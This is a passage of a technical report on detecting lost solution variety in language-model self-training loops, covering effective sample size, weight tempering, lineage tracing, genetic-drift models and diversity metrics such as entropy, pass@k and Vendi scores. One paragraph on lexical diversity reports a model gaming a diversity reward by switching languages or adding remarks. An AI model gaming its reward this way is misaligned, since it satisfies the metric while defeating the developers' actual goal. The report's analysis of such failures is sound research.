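If the effective sample size (ESS) fraction falls from its fresh-data value of 0.8 to 0.2, VCPO halves the learning rate. The fresh-data value comes from the first training step and can be below 1 because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. VCPO limits the weights in the update but calculates the ESS from the unlimited weights, because limiting them would hide a drop in ESS. To minimise the variance of the weighted gradient, VCPO also subtracts a baseline from the rewards.

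| Task | Lag (updates) | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025 | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

VCPO roughly matched synchronous training, which waits for fresh answers, in 40 to 70 per cent of the computing time, and it remained stable at a lag of 128 updates. Each of its two components helped separately, and the combination worked best. This is good evidence that a falling ESS gives a usable early warning of unstable training, but weaker evidence that ESS is the best warning sign. Smaller updates also keep the two versions of the model closer together, so a rule based on KL divergence might achieve something similar.

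*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights instead of the learning rate. It raises every weight for a prompt to a power α between 0 and 1. The weights are unchanged at α = 1 and equal at α = 0. Lowering α never lowers the ESS, so a simple search finds the largest α that reaches a target ESS. The target in the experiments was 6.8, or 85 per cent of eight answers.

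For the eight weights at the start of this section, the search would give an α of about 0.39. The largest weight would drop from 0.50 to 0.24 and the smallest would rise from 0.04 to 0.09 (calculated here). However, tempering changes the target from the current model to a distribution proportional to π^α · μ^(1−α), which lies between the current model and the old version. TETPO therefore tempers the weights only for prompts that need it, and only as much as necessary.

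Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues tested TETPO with lags drawn at random between 1 and 32 updates, repeating each run with three random seeds. With TETPO, Qwen3-Base-1.7B reached an average accuracy of 44.4 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, against 42.3 for the best of four other methods and 34.2 for ordinary GRPO. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the corresponding figures were 18.5, 16.2 and 12.6 per cent. During training, M2PO, which drops tokens with extreme ratios, peaked early and then declined, while GEPO, which rescales the weights by a fixed rule, had sudden drops. The comparison did not include VCPO.

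A developer who does not want to compute the ESS can bound it with the KL divergence. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, start from another form of the definition, ESS = n / (1 + Var(w)), which holds for importance weights because they average 1. The variance equals the chi-squared divergence between the two versions, and one plus that divergence is never less than exp(KL). Hence

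ESS ≤ n · exp(−KL),

where KL is the divergence of the current model from the old one. The earlier figures for ideal best-of-4 respect this bound. After one round the divergence is 0.64 nats, which allows an ESS fraction of at most 53 per cent, and the true value is 44 per cent. After five rounds the limit is 0.27 per cent and the true value 0.20 per cent (the limits are calculated here).

Ma and colleagues use the bound to decide how long to keep old data. They assume that the divergence grows steadily with the number of updates, so that the value of a stored answer decays exponentially with age, and they multiply its chance of reuse by exp(−age/τ). The developer must tune τ. They report gains of 46 per cent on a search task and 367 per cent on the puzzle game Sokoban over training that uses each answer once, whereas reuse without the age factor consistently made results worse. These results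 support discarding old data quickly, but they do not test the bound, because the method never measures the divergence.

A large KL divergence proves that the ESS is low, but a small one does not prove that it is high. Suppose the old model gives a certain answer with probability 0.00001 and the current model gives it with probability 0.01, while all other answers keep their relative frequencies. The KL divergence is only 0.06 nats, so the bound allows an ESS fraction of up to 94 per cent. The true fraction is 9 per cent, because that one answer has a weight of 1,000 (calculated here).

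### What the ESS cannot detect

A more serious weakness is that the ESS compares only the samples in the batch, so it cannot detect a good answer that is missing. In the same example, the rare answer does not appear in 999 out of 1,000 batches of 100 answers from the old model. All the answers in those batches have the same weight, so the formula returns a perfect ESS of 100. If a loop has stopped producing one of the solutions to a problem, the ESS can still be high because the remaining solutions can share the weight evenly.

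*Learning to Bias* (Srivastava and Darve, 2026) concludes that effective sample size (ESS) "does not by itself certify accuracy". The paper compared particle filters that estimate a robot's position and motion from ambiguous distance readings. In the hardest test, the filter with the highest ESS had about 15,050 effective particles out of 50,000, or 30 per cent, but its 90 per cent credible regions contained the true state only 27 per cent of the time. In an easier test, another filter had a similar ESS of 23 per cent, and its regions contained the true state 84 per cent of the time. Within the hardest test, particle filters with higher ESS did tend to do better, so ESS had some value for comparing methods on the same problem.

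The measure also doesn't depend on the content of the answers. Eight correct solutions that differ only in punctuation have an ESS of 8, the same as eight that use different methods. That is why the larger model of Yuan and colleagues did well by this measure despite producing fewer distinct solutions. Detecting such narrowing requires measuring the variety of the outputs.

Srivastava and Darve record the ESS before resampling, because resampling resets all the weights to 1/N and an ESS computed afterwards is always N. The equivalent mistake in a loop is to compute it from the finished training set, where every kept answer counts once. Even when a developer measures it at the right moment, the ESS reflects only the current round. Each round starts again with equal weights, so a series of healthy values doesn't show how many variants have disappeared along the way. The final values that Luo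 and colleagues report for four particles have the same limitation, because an ESS of 3 may describe three independent attempts or copies of one attempt that have only just begun to differ.

The ESS computed from likelihood ratios also tends to fall as answers get longer, because an answer's weight can be the product of thousands of token ratios, and small differences accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.03, so that a typical token becomes about 3 per cent more or less likely. If the total is roughly normal, the expected ESS fraction for an answer of T tokens is exp(−0.0009 · T). That is 41 per cent for 1,000 tokens and under 3 per cent for 4,000 (calculated here), although the model has changed equally per token in both cases. If answers grow longer from round to round, the ESS will fall even if training is just as stable,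 so developers should compare it only between answers of similar length.

One way to remove this effect is to take the geometric mean of the token ratios, as the reinforcement-learning method GSPO does. This mean is much steadier, but it is no longer the weight that corrects for the difference between the two versions, and an ESS computed from it no longer reflects the variance.

The ratios may also be inexact. Many pipelines sample only from the most likely tokens at each step, which gives all other tokens a probability of zero. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues sampled this way but calculated the ratios from the probabilities before this cut-off, and describe the resulting ESS as an approximation. To calculate ESS exactly, the program must record which tokens were available at every step. Without that record, the trend over a training run is more trustworthy than any single value.

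## Tracing which early solutions survive

A particle filter can have a healthy effective sample size (ESS) at every step and still end with a population that descends from a single particle. Suppose it starts with four particles, A to D, and at each of three steps the current four have weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The ESS is then 3.8 out of 4 every time. Suppose also that each resampling gives one particle two offspring, two particles one each and the fourth none. The population could develop like this:

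| | Founders of the four current particles | Founders left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| After step 1 | A, A, B, C | 3 |
| After step 2 | A, A, A, B | 2 |
| After step 3 | A, A, A, A | 1 |

Each step removes only one particle, but the losses accumulate because a founder cannot come back once its last descendant is gone. This accumulated loss is called path degeneracy. The four final particles may have different recent histories, but they all share the same beginning, so the filter has only one sample of the early path.

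Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, traced founders as language models solved problems. Like Luo and colleagues, they used SMC on masked diffusion models, and they gave each of 16 particles a label that its copies inherit. On GSM8K, an average of 5.2 founders still had descendants when LLaDA-1.5 finished its answers, compared with 1.1 for Dream-7B, another open model. The filter used multinomial resampling, the simplest rule, which draws each new particle independently in proportion to weight. Each resampling reset the ESS to its maximum of 16, even though founders were disappearing.

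Founders can be lost even when all particles have equal weight. Ahmadi and colleagues calculate that if 16 equally weighted particles each have a different founder, one multinomial step leaves 10.3 founders on average. A family with total weight w survives a step of N draws with probability 1 − (1 − w)ᴺ. Resampling rules that space their draws evenly would keep all 16 founders, but an alignment loop samples its answers independently, so the multinomial rule is the closer comparison.

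The lost families can include correct solutions. According to *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026), the weight of a half-finished solution does not reliably predict whether the finished one will be correct. When Ahmadi and colleagues switched to a method that discards fewer low-weight particles, the number of surviving founders on GSM8K with LLaDA-1.5 rose from 5.2 to 10.0. The share of problems with at least one correct particle rose in all twelve settings, by 1.8 to 25.6 percentage points.

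### How fast lineages merge

Path degeneracy has its own measure, which uses the number of offspring instead of the weights. Let vᵢ be the number of offspring of particle i. If someone picks two of the N new particles at random, the probability that they have the same parent is

c = [v₁(v₁ − 1) + … + v_N(v_N − 1)] / [N(N − 1)].

The numerator counts sibling pairs and the denominator counts all pairs. In the example, c is 2/12, or about 0.17, at every step.

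Koskela, Johansen and colleagues (2019), in *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems*, treat c as the rate at which pairs of lineages merge. Under multinomial resampling, the expected value of c for given weights is exactly 1/ESS, which is 0.26 in the example, so a lower ESS means faster merging. Even when all weights are equal and ESS reaches its maximum of N, pairs still merge at a rate of 1/N per step, so path degeneracy continues.

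Their main result is that, as the number of particles grows, the family tree of a sample of particles converges to Kingman's coalescent, a random tree from population genetics. The tree is traced backwards in time, and every pair of remaining lineages merges at the same average rate. Time in this tree is the running total of c. On average, two randomly chosen particles should reach a common ancestor when the total is about 1, and a whole population of N when it is about 2(1 − 1/N). For four particles that is 1.5, so the population in the example, which reached a common ancestor at 0.5, did so earlier than expected.

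If the ESS stays close to N, the total grows by 1/N per step and the expected time to a common ancestor is about 2(N − 1) steps. For 16 particles, that means about 6 steps until four founders are left, 14 until two and 30 until one (calculated here from the limiting tree). Doubling the number of particles roughly doubles these times, and an ESS of N/2 roughly halves them. The formula gives only a rough timescale, because the standard deviation of the actual time is about 1.1N, more than half the average.

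The proof requires multinomial resampling, weights within fixed bounds and random moves that can take a particle almost anywhere. Koskela and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a filter that breaks the last two conditions, and tried three other resampling rules. The time to a common ancestor still grew in proportion to N. But their smallest filters had 128 particles, so the figures for 16 are an extrapolation.

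### Drift in a loop

The same process run forwards is the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift. Each generation is a random sample of N individuals from the previous one, drawn with replacement. No variant has an advantage, but chance changes the frequencies each generation, and a variant that leaves no copies is lost.

Let p be the frequency of each variant, and measure variety by 1 − Σp², the probability that two random draws are different variants. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies the model to learners that train on samples from their predecessors. Expected variety after t rounds is the starting variety multiplied by

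(1 − 1/N)ᵗ,

because in each round two draws have a 1/N chance of copying the same individual.

In a loop, N is the number of answers to a prompt that the developer retains for training, and the variants are different solutions that earn the same reward. After ten rounds, 52 per cent of the variety remains with 16 retained answers per prompt, and 6 per cent remains with 4 (both calculated here). Selection plays no part in this loss. If the model starts with five equally common solutions to the babysitting problem, the chance that two answers use different solutions falls from 80 per cent to 42 per cent with 16 retained answers and to about 5 per cent with 4.

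Averages over many prompts can hide the loss of solution types on individual prompts. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves for a simple word-frequency model that the expected frequency of a variant stays the same from round to round. If algebraic and arithmetic solutions are equally common at the start, drift could leave half the prompts with only algebra and half with only arithmetic, without changing the overall shares.

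The right N can differ from the number of retained answers. Population geneticists use the effective population size, which is the size of an ideal population that would lose variety at the same rate. When answers have unequal weights, the effective sample size (ESS) replaces N for that round. When N changes between rounds, the rounds with the fewest answers affect the loss of variety most. Nine rounds with 16 answers and one with 2 leave 28 per cent of the original variety, about as much as ten rounds with 8 (calculated here).

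Keeping old data in the training set raises the effective size. In the process that Riis analyses, each round replaces a fraction α of the corpus with M newly sampled words and keeps the rest. The variance of a variant's frequency p after one round is α²p(1 − p)/M, so the effective size is M/α². By the same formula, a loop that drew half of its training data from earlier rounds and sampled 16 new answers per prompt would have an effective size of 64, and would keep 85 per cent of its variety after ten rounds. Both figures are this report's own calculations and assume that the old half still has the current frequencies.

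A developer may also want to know how likely one particular solution is to survive. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that a variant with m copies in the original dataset is still present k rounds later with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−m · gₖ),

where g₁ = 1 and each later value is gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ). The following values are calculated here from their bound.

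| Copies among the answers retained in round 0 | Minimum chance of survival after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 16% |
| 2 | 46% | 29% |
| 4 | 71% | 50% |
| 8 | 92% | 75% |

If 16 retained answers consist of five solutions with 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 copies, and only chance determines which are kept, at least 1.9 of the five should survive ten rounds on average. A loop that ends with two has therefore lost about as many as expected by chance.

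### Do models copy frequencies exactly?

All these figures assume that the learner exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data and that each prompt is a separate population. These assumptions can be unrealistic. For example, best-of-n keeps one answer per prompt, so the formula predicts no variety after the first round, but fine-tuning on that answer does not eliminate the others.

Gilestro tested the assumption on small neural networks for which the true distribution was known. Two sequence-generating networks lost variety more slowly than drift predicts because they assigned some probability to items absent from their training data. An image-generating network lost variety faster because it concentrated on its most common outputs. After fifteen rounds of training on its own generated images of handwritten digits, it produced only one of the original thirty kinds. Adding one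 parameter to the drift model, for smoothing or sharpening, reproduced either departure.

The paper's experiments on large language models concern merging models and do not measure this bias, so its direction in an alignment loop is unknown. A language model smooths its output distribution by never giving a text zero probability, but sampling at a temperature below 1 sharpens it. A developer could measure the net effect by training a model, without any selection, on answers to a prompt in known proportions and comparing those with the proportions in the model's samples. This test is proposed here and has not been tried on language models.

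Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, found a case in which drift alone was an accurate guide. They derived the probability that no variant has disappeared by round τ, which is the product over all variants of

1 − exp(−2N · pᵢ / τ),

where pᵢ is the initial frequency of variant i. They then trained a small network to predict a random sequence with 30 states, and retrained it on its own predictions until it lost one of the states. Over 100 repetitions, the first loss came after 311 rounds on average, and the distribution of these times closely matched the formula.

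Benati and colleagues gave their network 100,000 samples per round for only 30 states, which may explain why it copied the frequencies so well. In their simulations, the formula was reliable only from about 200 samples per round, so it is not reliable for 4 or 16 answers to one prompt. It might suit variants that occur throughout a training set, such as a layout style, but they leave tests on large language models to future work.

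Drift is also the wrong explanation if the way a model generates its output favours some variants. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on its own pictures, restarting from the original model each time and using no verifier. Within six rounds, the images deteriorated badly on all four datasets. The most important factor was the guidance scale. Raising it makes images follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety, much as lowering the temperature does for text. High guidance exaggerated fine detail a little more each round, while low guidance blurred the images.

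Yoon and colleagues model this on animal breeding in which only individuals within a certain range of a trait reproduce. They represent high guidance as selecting the 5 per cent of images with the most fine detail. The average of the trait then shifts by a constant amount per round and its variance settles above zero, whereas pure drift has no preferred direction and eventually removes all the variance. Sampling settings can therefore act as a hidden selection rule in a loop. If repeated runs keep moving in the same direction although the rewards are equal, the temperature is one of the first things to check.

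Training on some prompts can also reduce the variety of answers to others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different final answers that a model gave to each question during reinforcement learning. The count fell below the original model's even on questions that the model had not yet solved. Training had no correct answers to concentrate on for these questions, so the paper concludes that the loss of variety had spread from the solved ones. The Wright–Fisher formula, applied to one prompt at a time, omits this effect because it treats each prompt as a separate population.

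### Labelling the first solutions

Newly sampled answers do not descend from particular earlier answers, so a developer needs a substitute for tracing ancestry. The most direct substitute is to group the reference model's correct answers to a set of prompts by solution strategy, then count how many of those strategies still appear in each later round.

Solutions to word problems can be easy to label. The list of equations that Yuan and colleagues used to remove duplicates would separate most solutions to the babysitting problem. For proofs, programs and essays, a person or another model has to judge which answers use the same approach. The final answer is an even simpler label, and *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* uses it as a proxy for variety. But all correct solutions to a mathematics problem have the same final answer, so this label only distinguishes between attempts when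 some of them are wrong.

The main drawback is the amount of sampling needed, since small batches miss rare strategies. A strategy that makes up 2 per cent of a model's answers is absent from 52 per cent of batches of 32 (calculated here), so a single zero is weak evidence that it has gone. The labels can also overstate survival, because a strategy that died out on one prompt may return if the model still uses it on others. Gilestro found that counting rare variants overstated the health of networks that smooth, because these networks kept producing a few examples of everything in the wrong proportions. It is safer to record each strategy's frequency as well as its presence.

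Ahmadi and colleagues showed that counting founders works during decoding, where copies inherit exact labels. None of the studies discussed here has followed labelled strategies from round 0 through several rounds of training, so the method is untested for alignment loops.

### The likelihood of early answers

The second substitute needs no new samples. The developer stores some correct answers from round 0 and calculates how likely each later model is to generate them. This takes one forward pass per stored answer, which uses much less compute than generating new answers, and it can show that a strategy is becoming less likely long before it disappears from small batches.

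With a right-or-wrong verifier, the baseline is again each correct answer's original probability divided by the pass rate. The gap between the ideal loop and the model of round t is the average, over stored correct answers to a prompt, of

log p₀(answer) + log(1/pass rate) − log pₜ(answer).

This is the KL divergence of the ideal loop from the current model. It reverses the direction of the excess defined earlier, which makes it more sensitive to lost solutions. Suppose the ideal loop gives each of five solutions a probability of 0.2, but the current model gives one of them 0.96 and the others 0.01 each. The earlier measure is 1.39 nats and can never exceed 1.61 in this example. The new one is 2.08 nats and grows without limit as the probabilities of the four rare solutions approach zero. Gilestro used the same direction for networks that smooth, but measured the divergence from real data.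 The version for loops is derived here and has not been tested on language models.

Like the earlier measure, the probability a model gives a stored answer changes with harmless changes of layout. Comparing strategies with one another helps, because a change of layout should affect them all about equally, whereas a lost strategy's probability falls relative to the rest. Memorisation causes the opposite error. A model trained on a stored answer may give it a high probability while rarely using its method in new wording, so the developer should keep the stored answers out of the training set.

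### Recording parents

In some pipelines, new answers come from specific earlier ones, their parents. A model may revise an earlier answer, continue a promising beginning, as in *ReST-RL*, or train again on stored answers. The program can record each new answer's parent, and counting each parent's offspring then gives the merger rate c directly. The running total of c shows how close the population is to a single founder.

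Ancestry records take little space. *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* (2025) notes that if a program deletes branches with no current descendants and merges chains of single children, the tree for P particles never has more than 2P nodes. A loop with 10,000 current answers would need at most 20,000 entries, however long it runs.

Rebuilding such links afterwards is much harder. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used multiple AI agents to search papers, code repositories and documentation for the sources of popular fine-tuning datasets. Starting from 83 datasets, the search found 430 datasets with 971 links between them. In one collection, 46 per cent of the examples were redundant because it included both a dataset and a larger one that already contained it. Lineage records can therefore expose hidden repetition, but these links connect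 whole datasets, not individual answers.

In an ordinary loop, early solutions influence later ones mostly through the model's parameters, and recorded parent links miss that influence. A revised answer can also abandon its parent's strategy, so the tree may show a surviving lineage even though the original solution is gone. Parent links are exact for SMC decoding, but no study discussed here has used them to measure path degeneracy in training.

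### Prompts that stop yielding accepted answers

The easiest substitute for tracing uses data that every loop already has. The developer counts the prompts that had at least one accepted answer in round 0 but have none in a later round. These prompts have lost all their solutions, at least among the sampled answers.

This substitute also has the most evidence behind it. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning, with either the common reverse-KL penalty or no KL penalty, could solve only about 85 per cent of the problems they could solve before. Such training usually improves accuracy on a single attempt, so a developer who tracks only average accuracy may not notice the loss.

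Chance produces many false alarms. A prompt with a steady pass rate of 10 per cent yields no correct answer in 43 per cent of batches of eight (calculated here). To estimate how many false alarms to expect, the developer can sample the reference model twice and count the prompts that succeed in the first batch and fail in the second. Only a later count clearly above this number suggests a real loss. This check is proposed here and has not been tested in a loop. The measure also misses prompts that still yield correct answers but have lost four of their five solutions.

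A prompt without accepted answers may also be recoverable. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a model that had trained many times on the same solution texts. After later fine-tuning on unrelated instructions, it failed all four attempts at many problems it had previously solved, while a model that had trained on fresh solutions kept most of its ability. The paper finds that the later training suppressed the first model's reasoning without erasing it. Drawing more samples or briefly retraining the model can therefore help distinguish a solution it has lost from one it has only stopped using. Loops that replay stored answers risk the same fragility, because it came from repeating the same texts.

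## Measuring the variety of the model's outputs

Tracing follows solutions that a developer labelled or stored in round 0, so it does not reveal a loss that nobody labelled, such as a narrowing of style in essays. To detect such a loss, the developer has to measure how much the current model's answers differ from one another. Several metrics do this using only samples or token probabilities. Their values depend on the sampling temperature and often on the number of samples, so the developer should keep both the same in every round.

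### Token entropy and whole-answer entropy

At each position in an answer, the model assigns a probability p to every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities is −Σ p log p, which is 0 if one token has probability 1 and log m if m tokens each have probability 1/m. Token entropy is the average over all positions in the sampled answers. Training software can log it with very little extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. Companies that sell access to a closed model usually do not reveal all of these probabilities.

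Whole-answer entropy applies the same formula to complete answers. There are far too many possible answers to sum over, but averaging −log p(answer | prompt) over a sample of the model's answers gives an estimate. Since an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, whole-answer entropy grows with length. If every answer has 100 tokens and the token entropy is 0.07 nats, the whole-answer entropy is 7 nats, the same as for about 1,100 equally likely answers (calculated here). So a model with low token entropy can still word its answers in many ways, although they may all use the same strategy.

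Neither entropy distinguishes useful variety from a variety of mistakes. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, show that with a right-or-wrong verifier, whole-answer entropy is exactly

H(right or wrong) + P(right) · H(right answers) + P(wrong) · H(wrong answers),

where H stands for entropy and P for probability. The table applies this to the babysitting problem, assuming 50 equally likely wrong answers at the start (calculated here).

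| Model | Correct solutions | Wrong answers | Whole-answer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Five, at 0.1 each | Fifty, at 0.01 each | 3.45 |
| After an ideal loop | Five, at 0.2 each | None | 1.61 |
| After a bad loop | One, at 0.5 | Fifty, at 0.01 each | 2.65 |

The ideal loop removes only mistakes, yet it ends with lower entropy than the bad loop, which loses four of the five correct solutions and keeps every mistake.

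Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, therefore use an effective entropy that averages −log p over all sampled answers but counts each wrong one as zero. As they acknowledge, the result depends on the number of correct answers as well as their variety. In the table, effective entropy rises from 1.15 nats for the reference model to 1.61 after the ideal loop, although the five solutions are as evenly spread as before. Dividing it by the pass rate and then adding log(pass rate) removes this effect and gives the entropy among correct answers alone, which is 1.61 nats in the first two rows and zero in the third. This correction follows from the definitions but has not been tested in a loop, and it still treats every rewording as a new answer.

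### Pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The obvious estimate takes the observed pass rate, c correct answers out of n, and calculates 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ. On average this comes out too low. The standard unbiased estimator, which Yu and colleagues credit to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. With 3 correct answers among 64 samples,

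pass@16 = 1 − (48 · 47 · 46) / (64 · 63 · 62) ≈ 0.585,

whereas the obvious estimate gives 0.54 (both calculated here). The cost is at least k samples per prompt, each of which the verifier must check.

The formula uses nothing about the answers except how many are correct. If all 64 answers to the babysitting problem are correct, pass@16 is 1 whether they use five strategies or one. Improved accuracy can also hide a loss of variety. If the pass rate rises from 30 to 90 per cent while four of the five strategies disappear, pass@16 still rises from 0.997 to almost exactly 1.

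A model's pass@k can stay almost constant while its answers become less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per question from versions of the open model Olmo 3. On GSM8K, pass@16 was between 94 and 97 per cent for every version they analysed, while the average difference in meaning between answers to the same question fell by as much as 70 per cent (calculated here from their figures). In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, reinforcement learning with GRPO barely changed a three-billion-parameter model's pass@64 on MATH problems (92.8 per cent before, 93.0 after), but reduced its effective number of correct strategies by about 6 per cent.

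Pass@k does detect prompts that the model can no longer solve at all. A histogram of pass rates gives more detail about these prompts and needs no extra samples. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such histograms to show that GRPO and RLOO, a related method, push the pass rates of GSM8K training questions towards either 0 or 1 over 50 epochs, a split that is not visible in average accuracy.

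### Counting strategies

The most direct way to measure lost solutions is to count the distinct strategies among the correct answers. This count can use the same labels, based on equations or a model's judgement, as tracing does.

The number of distinct strategies counted rises with the number of correct answers sampled. If five strategies are equally common, 4 correct answers contain 2.95 distinct strategies on average and 16 contain 4.86 (calculated here). A loop that raises the pass rate can therefore seem to add strategies even if their frequencies among correct answers have not changed. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models on the same solved problems with equal numbers of correct answers. They found that training with effective entropy produced more distinct strategies than ordinary GRPO.

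The pass@k formula can make the same adjustment without discarding answers. If strategy j accounts for cⱼ of the c correct answers, the expected number of strategies in a random group of m is the sum over all strategies of

1 − C(c − cⱼ, m) / C(c, m).

If 16 correct answers are divided 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 among five strategies, a random sample of four answers contains 2.64 strategies on average. Ecologists use this calculation, called rarefaction, to compare species counts from samples of different sizes. Using it in alignment loops is an untested proposal.

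Strategies can also become very rare before they vanish. Yu and colleagues therefore calculate an effective number of strategies, the exponential of the entropy of their frequencies among correct answers. Five equally common strategies give an effective number of 5, but if one has a frequency of 0.96 and the other four 0.01 each, the effective number is 1.25 (calculated here).

The way training works also supports grouping answers by method. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, had a language model label the methods in correct solutions to MATH problems, then calculated how a small training step on one solution would change the probability of another. A step tended to raise the probability of solutions that used the same method, and to lower or barely change the probability of the others. The labels therefore correspond roughly to groups of answers whose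 probabilities rise and fall together in training.

From the same theory they derive a cheap warning index that needs no labels. Let vᵢ be the gradient of log p(answer i) with respect to the model's raw token scores. For G answers, the index is

|v₁ + … + v_G|² / (|v₁|² + … + |v_G|²).

The metric equals 1 if the gradients are unrelated and G if they are identical. In the reported reinforcement-learning runs, it passed an alarm threshold of 1.013 before accuracy collapsed. That threshold is so close to 1 that a developer would have to recalibrate it for each model. The metric may also behave differently in a rejection-sampling loop.

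Language models that label or rate answers make mistakes. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports that such judges often rated low-quality answers as less diverse. If a loop improves quality, such a judge's diversity ratings could rise even if the answers became no more varied. Yu and colleagues guarded against labelling errors by fixing the grouping in advance and having people audit it, which adds to the cost.

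### Embeddings and the Vendi score

Stories or advice may have no clear strategies to count, but we can still compare their meanings with an embedding model. It turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The simplest measure of variety is the average cosine distance between pairs of answers, which is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and 1 if every pair is at right angles.

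The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of answers. For K answers, it takes the K × K table of cosine similarities, divides it by K, finds the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_K, and computes

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The score is 1 when all K answers are identical and K when their embeddings are all at right angles to one another. Eight copies of one answer and eight of an unrelated one score 2. Sixteen answers that all have a similarity of 0.9 to one another score 1.76 (calculated here) without forming groups, so a score near 2 does not prove that the model has two strategies. Both measures need one embedding per answer, which takes much less compute than having a large model judge the answers.

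A diversity score computed from embeddings depends on what the embedding captures. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with a similar number by language models on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the Vendi scores were close, at 89.0 for people and 83.8 for models. With an embedding of style, they were 3.3 and 1.57. Embeddings of meaning can also make different solutions to one mathematics problem look like near-duplicates, because the solutions all discuss the same quantities, such as wages and minutes.

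### Lexical diversity

Lexical measures compare words or characters, so they need only the text and run almost instantly. The usual one divides the number of distinct n-grams (short sequences of words or characters) by the total number of n-grams. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) notes that this ratio falls as more text is pooled, even if the source has not changed. The paper therefore compares answers in pairs, dividing the number of four-character sequences that two answers share by the number that appear in either.

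Some evidence suggests that lexical measures track other kinds of variety. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found an average rank correlation of 0.88 between n-gram diversity and token entropy during training, over four settings. But both measures depend on wording, so they may agree even when both miss a loss of strategies. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared n-grams with embeddings and a language-model judge on creative writing. All three ranked whole methods fairly similarly by the novelty of their output, with correlations of at least 0.72. They agreed less on individual outputs, and the n-gram scores were already near their maximum for texts the judge placed in the middle of its five-point scale.

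Lexical diversity scores are also easy to game. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a model rewarded for varied four-word sequences on mathematics problems often switched to another language or added remarks about how hard the problem was. It was also less accurate on a single attempt than a model trained without this reward. A developer who selects answers by such a score can no longer use it to diagnose degeneracy.

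### Loss of meaning with no loss of words

Karouzos and colleagues compare several of these measures on the same outputs. Their study covers 13 versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from the original text predictor to the finished assistants, and 15 tasks ranging from mathematics to story-writing. They used a temperature of 0.6 and removed the models' reasoning before measuring, so the results apply only to final answers.

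The versions come from three lines of training, called Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Think was first trained on about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models. Instruct started from that version of Think and was trained on answers from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, followed by reinforcement learning. RL-Zero had only the reinforcement learning stage. The table shows how each stage changed the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage of the original model's value.

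| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of model-written answers did the most damage, and a loop's training step also fine-tunes on model-written answers. The comparison is imperfect because the loop trains on the model's own answers, while Think learned from the answers of two other models.

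For both finished assistants, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 out of 16, while lexical diversity, corrected for length, held steady or rose on most tasks. In story-writing, Think's stories became more similar even as their wording became more varied. Its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and its lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Mathematics was an exception, with Think's lexical score falling from 0.45 to 0.32 on GSM8K and MATH algebra. A lexical measure may therefore give some warning in a mathematics loop, but it could be badly misleading in one that trains a general assistant.

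Karouzos and colleagues also separated the removal of wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones. They computed the embedding distance for all 16 answers, and again for only the correct answers when there were at least two. The part of the drop in distance that remains in the second measurement is due to narrowing among correct answers. It made up 83 per cent of the drop on IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions, 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics, 38 per cent on the programming benchmark MBPP, and under 10 per cent on HumanEval.

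The HumanEval figure is the least reliable because the original model solved only 14 per cent of the benchmark's 164 problems in 16 attempts, so its correct answers come from at most 23 problems (calculated here). Anyone running a loop that starts from a weak model will have the same difficulty, and should compare rounds only on prompts that the models from both rounds solve several times.

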